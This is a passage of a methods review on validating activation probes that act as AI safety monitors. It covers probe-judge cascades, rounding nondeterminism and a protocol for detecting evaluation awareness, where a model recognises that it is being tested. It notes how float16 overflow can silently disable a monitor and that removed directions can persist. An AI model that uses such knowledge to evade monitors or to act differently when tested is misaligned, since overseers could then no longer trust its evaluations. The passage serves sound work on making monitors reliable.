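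Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the inputs in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of inputs to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

They compared these settings on the test data and argue that this is acceptable because they varied only one parameter. Any inflation is probably small, but most of the error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The cost savings are much too large to come from this use of the test data.

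Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement that sent 35% of the items to the judges and kept 99% of the judges' AUROC. They did not measure how many unsafe answers the probe let through.

### Numerical differences between runs

The same probe can give different verdicts on the same prompt because of rounding. Computers round each number they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order can depend on how many requests the server processes together, and the amount of rounding depends on the number format.

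In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Khatri varied the numerical format and how many prompts were processed together, then compared each probe's classifications of the same examples.

| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Changed when the generated text matched | Changed when the text differed |
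|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Probes that read only the prompt, as the Gemini probes do, were therefore very stable. Later in the response, verdicts changed mainly because the text itself changed. A tiny rounding difference can alter which token the model writes next, and everything after that may differ. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the number of prompts processed together changed the 20th token in 25% of cases.

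These changes barely affected accuracy or AUROC, because about as many verdicts flipped in each direction. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by 0.31 percentage points on average and AUROC by 0.05 points. To check whether an alarm is repeatable, an analyst has to compare verdicts example by example.

In Khatri's tasks, the correct label depended only on the prompt, so a changed verdict was always an inconsistency. When a probe monitors the model's answers, a changed verdict might be correct, because the new answer may be safer or more harmful than the old one. Investigators who want to reproduce an alarm should therefore save the generated text and run the probe on it, instead of asking the model to answer again.

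These results may understate the problem for safety monitors. The tasks were easy, and Khatri processed at most 16 prompts together, fewer than a busy server might. Harder tasks would put more examples close to the threshold, where a small change in score can reverse the classification.

Rounding can also disable a monitor. In another 16-bit format, float16, the numbers inside the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 became too large to represent, and every activation from the middle layer onwards was undefined. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, an undefined score never exceeds a threshold, so a monitor without a separate check for undefined values would never raise an alarm.

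## A validation protocol and the claims each step supports

The order of these checks matters because once an analyst has seen the test scores, no later step can make the choices independent of them. A hypothetical study shows how the steps fit together. A research team wants to detect evaluation awareness in one model and has 1,000 tasks, such as exam questions, coding problems and requests for advice. The sizes in its plan are illustrative, but the results cited from named studies are real.

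### Dividing the tasks and framings

The tasks come from five benchmarks and five collections of user requests, with 100 tasks from each. The team reserves one benchmark and one collection for the test set and divides the other 800 tasks among all four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Framings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | 320 | 6 test, 6 deployment | Compute the direction and train a text-only classifier |
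| Selection | 160 | The same 12 | Choose the layer, token position and steering strength |
| Threshold | 160 | The same 6 deployment framings | Set the alarm |
| Test | 360, including 200 from the reserved sources | The same 12, plus 2 new ones of each kind | Measure final performance once |

Each task and all its paraphrases and translations stay in one set. The team writes every task in two formats, as a benchmark question and as a casual message, and combines each format with every framing. This gives 24 prompts per estimation task and 7,680 in the whole estimation set. The label depends only on the framing, so task, source and format are balanced between the classes and cancel in the difference of means. Six framings of each kind may be enough for one detector, but ranking several models could take many more.

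### Fixing the analysis before the test

Before opening the test set, the team records the direction, layer, token position, sign, threshold, text-only classifier, exclusion rules and planned comparisons. This is called preregistration. The team can also publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

The record includes what the team will claim for each possible result. For example, if the direction fails on new framings, the team will claim only that it separates the framings used to estimate it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) specified a claim in advance for every outcome, including failure. All three checks in its first stage failed, which led to a redesign of the next stage rather than lower thresholds.

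*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) adds the useful rule of deciding whether an experiment ran as planned before asking whether it supports the hypothesis. A loading error can produce an AUROC near 0.5 that looks like a real negative result. Researchers who have already seen the score may find it easier to excuse an error that helped them.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, preregistered five hypotheses about how models represent confidence. Two were false, one had partial support, one had none, and they could not test the last. The partly supported hypothesis was that probes predicting whether a model's answers will be inconsistent can use earlier layers for factual questions than for maths problems. It passed the preregistered rule, but with only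 five depths to compare, a stricter test gave p = 0.052. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the analysis at 21 depths and found p = 0.004. They labelled this a follow-up because they had designed it after seeing the first result, and without that label the prediction would have looked much more successful.

### What the detection scores support

The team first tests the direction on the 160 test tasks with familiar sources and framings. A high AUROC supports the weak claim that the direction separates these two datasets. Even that claim requires splitting the data by task, because putting members of a matched pair in different splits can push the score far below chance, as happened in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*.

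To rule out chance and the choice of layer as explanations for the score, the team reruns the whole procedure with meaningless labels. The team swaps labels between whole framings, because swapping them within such closely matched tasks would be a poor control. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 familiar framings count as tests, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Without a control like this, a meaningless score can look like a result. For one of Manek's Qwen models, for example, Noël's control directions scored slightly higher on average than the published direction.

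A probe that passes a null test still needs to be evaluated on a test set. One probe passed Ghosh and colleagues' checks, which included a comparison with 20 shuffled-label runs. At the layer where it first became informative, its AUROC was 0.708 on 16 calibration examples but 0.33 on 12 test examples.

Next, the team scores benchmark questions and casual messages separately. If the direction separates tests from real requests within each format, the team can claim that format alone does not explain the separation. Without this step, the detector could misclassify real requests in benchmark format as tests, as Devbunova's standard probe did.

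Testing on the reserved sources and framings supports the claim "it transfers to new framings and sources". The team reports each combination of familiar and new sources and framings separately, because an average could hide a failure on new framings. Testing only on familiar sources can be badly misleading. Fomin found that probes with near-perfect scores did much worse on datasets left out of training. The team's claim is still limited because it tested four new framings, and adding tasks would not change that.

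To claim that the direction "adds to a text-only baseline", the team compares it with the text classifier on the same prompts. In this design, the comparison is informative only on new framings, because the label depends on the framing and a text classifier can score almost perfectly on the 12 familiar framings by memorising them.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. They trained the probes and a word-frequency classifier on their own data, then tested both, unchanged, on 800 requests from an outside dataset. The probes' AUROC was 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for the classifier. This supports the claims that the probes transfer and that they outperform that baseline, though a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

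Ghosh and colleagues found a less favourable result. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, including nine of the 11 with factual questions, the probe did no better than a word-frequency classifier at the first layer where the probe became informative. Without this baseline, they might have concluded that the models had assessed their own knowledge within the first 5% of their layers. The probe beat the word-frequency classifier at the probe's best layer in all 24 combinations, so activations in later layers may add information. But Ghosh and colleagues chose that layer on the same data, which favours the probe.

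### Causal use and alarms

Showing that a model uses a concept direction requires different evidence from showing that the direction works as a detector, and neither result implies the other. A detector can work by tracking a property that has no effect on the model's output, and a direction that steers the model can still be a poor detector.

To support the causal claim, the team adds the direction to the activations, removes it in a separate run to test whether it is necessary, and compares both effects with those of control vectors. The team also has to check that the removal worked. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that after a probe's direction was removed, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, because the information had survived along other directions.

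Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes what it finds. Jiang compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions, and found that most of the task performance depended on representations that had seemed irrelevant. Removing a property did the most damage at a different layer from the one where it was easiest to read. If a new probe can still detect evaluation awareness after the team's ablation, the model may still use it even if behaviour doesn't change. A change in behaviour would show only that the removed direction has an effect.

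To set the alarm threshold, the team takes each threshold task's highest score across its deployment prompts. Setting the threshold at the fourth-highest of these 160 scores gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of similar tasks will trigger a false alarm. With the minimum of 59 tasks, the threshold would have to be the highest score. The team then measures false alarms and detections on the test tasks. Skipping this step can leave an operator with a monitor like the one in Gao's study, which had a high AUROC but detected nothing at its 5% setting.

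A claim about live use would also require recent user traffic, because real requests may produce higher scores than the team's deployment framings.

In the final report, the team gives the score for every pair of framings and the full range of null results, as Noël recommends. It also publishes the prompts, the layers it searched, its handling of tokens and line breaks, and every departure from the plan. The team computes confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, because treating the 11,520 test prompts as independent would make the intervals much too narrow.

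### The eleven-gate contract

Li and colleagues turned similar checks into a contract of eleven gates, tests that a probe must pass before it can support particular claims. Eight gates concern prediction and two concern causes. The eleventh has no pass mark and measures how well a probe withstands deliberate perturbation, which can cause a probe to fail even if it works well in ordinary conditions. The table lists the other ten gates and their overall results in the original study, before Li and colleagues corrected its flawed splits.

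| Gate | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | | |
| Data | Examples represent the concept, without placeholders or badly unbalanced categories | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | Chosen layer lies 25–80% of the way through the model, with nearby layers reported | Passed |
| Shortcut | Rewording lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | Passed |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on new categories of harm | Passed |
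| Length | Matching for length changes AUROC by at most 5 points, or the analysis adjusts for length | Partial |
| Natural data | AUROC of at least 0.70 on natural data | Partial: 4 of 8 datasets tested, all passed |
| Input only | Probe beats a classifier on the input embeddings by at least 10 points | Passed |
| Shuffled labels | AUROC within 0.05 of chance after retraining | Passed |
| **Causes** | | |
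| Agreement | Three intervention methods rank their effects similarly across prompts | Failed in all four model families |
| Specificity | Removing the direction costs little general ability | Partial: Llama passed, Qwen3 failed, two families untested |

Five of the eight predictive gates passed and three were partial. A gate could pass without every configuration meeting the requirement. The input-only gate passed because the probe had the required lead in a majority of configurations, and the shuffled-label gate passed with significant results in 12 of 16 checks.

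The agreement gate compares steering along a logistic regression direction with attribution patching and distributed alignment search, and requires a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of methods. Attribution patching estimates how much replacing an activation would change the output. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction whose value can be swapped between prompts to change the output in a predicted way. Steering and alignment search correlated at 0.44 to 0.80, but attribution patching correlated with the other two at only −0.20 to 0.05.

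The directions may still have a causal role despite this failure. Li and colleagues also tried the agreement test on refusal, and it failed there too, even though interventions changed behaviour by 70.8 percentage points in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma. Because the test can fail when effects are this large, it needs recalibrating before a failure can count as strong evidence against a direction.

The specificity gate has a different problem because its test set was too small to apply the limit sensibly. Removing the direction from Qwen3 reduced its score from 25 to 22 correct answers on a set of 100 maths problems. Li and colleagues allow a loss of less than 2% of the original score, but losing even one of the 25 correct answers would be a 4% loss.

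Li and colleagues fixed their criteria on 17 April 2026 and later published five sets of changes. Four days after fixing the criteria, they replaced two of the three methods in the agreement gate. A script written a week after that also applied looser limits on lost ability than the contract allowed. They disclosed this and found that no verdict had changed from fail to pass. However, because two methods had been replaced, the agreement result did not test the original plan.

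### The SIEVE audit and the common ground

The forum post that described the prompt-tag probe also proposed SIEVE, the Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine. SIEVE first checks whether a probe detects the property on held-out data better than a text baseline. It then gives separate verdicts on whether adding the direction produces a behaviour and whether removing it weakens that behaviour. Missing evidence always leads to a weaker verdict.

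The SIEVE paper reports tests of three probes. The prompt-tag probe failed. A refusal probe passed the detection check, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.59 for simple text statistics. Removing its direction cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed them by two percentage points. Adding it raised refusals to 98%, well above every control, but subtracting it had about the same effect as subtracting a control direction, so the probe did not receive SIEVE's strongest verdict. The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues passed the detection check, but they had not published an intervention, so SIEVE classified the evidence as insufficient. Three selected cases are too few to estimate how often SIEVE gives the wrong verdict.

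SIEVE and the eleven-gate contract agree that a good detection score needs baselines and controls and cannot by itself show causal use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, largely agrees. Its six standards are control tasks, simple probes, causal tests, results across layers, a clear distinction between encoding and use, and repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits.

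SIEVE and the contract disagree mainly about safety monitors. SIEVE treats missing causal evidence as a gap in the case for any safety signal, whereas the contract requires causal evidence only for causal claims. The contract is more reasonable here, because an operator needs a monitor to catch harmful cases at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and this can be measured without causal evidence. A direction that the model uses might be more likely to survive further training, but neither scheme tests this.

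All three schemes also miss some of the most serious problems found in concept directions. None specifically requires keeping related examples together or estimating the direction from several framings. SIEVE takes the finished probe as given, so it cannot detect whether someone chose the layer using the test data. The contract's shortcut gate passed even though item numbers leaked information about the labels.

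### Cutoffs and evidence that the checks help

Li and colleagues call their numerical cutoffs operational choices unless they state a derivation, and say that 0.6 is not an established threshold for a causal mechanism. Other cutoffs are also set by convention. Ghosh and colleagues required an AUROC of 0.65, while the contract requires 0.70 on natural data and 0.75 on new categories of harm. The rule that a good layer lies 25–80% of the way through the model would exclude several of the best layers Manek reported for evaluation awareness.

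The strictness of a fixed cutoff can also depend on sample size. Through sampling noise alone, a meaningless direction would score outside the shuffled-label gate's range of 0.45 to 0.55 about 39% of the time with 50 examples per class, and about 8% of the time with 200. Comparing a probe with its own null distribution adjusts for this, although the usual 5% significance level is also a convention.

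None of the three schemes has evidence that probes passing it perform better in later use. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (*Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, 2022) examined 18 models that predict recovery from brain injury and 245 tests of those models on new patients. They rated the original studies with PROBAST, a checklist for bias, and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance remained in the new patients. On this scale, a fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 is a 50% loss.

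The median change was a gain of 8% for models from studies with a low risk of bias and a loss of 18% for those from studies with a high risk. This supports careful methods, but only two publications, covering four models, had a low risk of bias. One family of models from those publications accounted for 127 of the 245 tests, so its strengths could explain much of the difference. Poor methods also inflate the original score, which makes the later loss larger even if the model is no worse. The result is better evidence that good methods produce accurate scores than that they produce better models.

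Likewise, checking a finished probe can show an analyst what to change, but cannot itself improve the probe. For instance, adding matched harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced the false alarms of Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probe.

### Cost and unknown confounds

The detection tests need little computing. The hypothetical study requires activations from about 25,000 prompts but no generated answers. Noël's main experiments, with ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Writing the framings, converting tasks between formats and checking the results by hand would probably take much longer than the computing. Interventions need more computing than detection tests because the model has to generate answers at each setting and for each control. A small team could reasonably stop after the detection tests, provided it makes no claim about causes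 or alarms.

A more serious objection is that no checklist can list every confound in advance. Ghosh and colleagues found an error in an early version of their code that even a detailed plan might not have prevented. The code kept recording activations after the model had started to answer, so the probe had access to parts of the answer it was supposed to predict. They fixed the error and added an automatic test for it.

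Some checks can reveal problems that nobody listed. When every prompt ends in the same token, a probe on that token's embedding should perform at chance, because the model has not yet processed the question at the embedding layer. Ghosh and colleagues dropped one combination of model and task because this control had an AUROC of 0.634. Data from new sources or a test set written by people who have not seen the training data can also expose unknown confounds. Passing these tests makes a confound less likely, but the claim should still name the sources and framings on which the detector worked.

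### Test sets that wear out

A test set loses value each time someone uses its scores to improve a detector. With the team's 360 tasks, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.016. If the team tried ten equally good versions with independent errors, the highest score would be about 0.025 too high on average.

The problem continues after publication, because other researchers can tune their methods on the same public items. Several studies of evaluation awareness have chosen layers using the Situational Awareness Dataset. Baygin and colleagues recommend reserving the word "test" for data that play no part in development. By this standard, a benchmark can count as selection data even for a team using it for the first time, if the team's method comes from earlier work on that benchmark.

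*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, applied a strict version of this rule. It ran each system once on 80 test tasks and then ruled out any further use of the test set. The 80 validation tasks had guided several choices during development, so the study treats validation results as optimistic and reports them only alongside test results. Under this rule, a team cannot rerun the test to resolve an unclear result. A team that expects to revise its detector should therefore reserve a second test set with both new tasks and new framings.

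### Labels that come from other models

Careful data splitting cannot correct wrong labels. The team labelled prompts by whether they indicate a test, but evaluation awareness depends on whether the model recognises the prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues can compare the two because they trained their model to put a section sign in its answer when it believes it is being evaluated. When the prompt described the interaction as deployment, the sign still appeared in 98.3% of answers to MMLU questions. If the sign reflects what the model believed, labels based on the prompt's description would be wrong for almost all of these answers.

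Detectors have done poorly at predicting the sign before the model starts to reason. Across four datasets, the median AUROC was 0.661 for the best of ten probes. It was 0.717 for the best version of the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, and 0.632 for the best activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Donnelly and colleagues picked these methods by their results on the same datasets, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

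The sign is an imperfect label too. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model described as test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not on those where it suspected that someone was testing its behaviour (−0.09). On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, it appeared in only 6.3% of answers even when the model was told that it was being evaluated. Creating such a model also takes a lot of data, with 164,470 synthetic documents used in the first stage of training alone. Without labels of this kind, the team can claim only to detect prompts that indicate a test, not the model's awareness of one.

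Labels from safety judges raise the same concern. In their later study, Li and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if at least three of four judges agreed, but judges can make the same mistake. An earlier draft reported agreement with human labels for one group of conversations, but Li and colleagues withdrew those figures when they could not recover the completed label sheets.

A small human check can find errors that agreement between models would miss. Ghosh and colleagues had people review 200 automatically graded answers and found that 195 grades were correct. The other five were correct maths answers marked wrong because of their formatting, so the check showed the direction of the labels' bias as well as their error rate.
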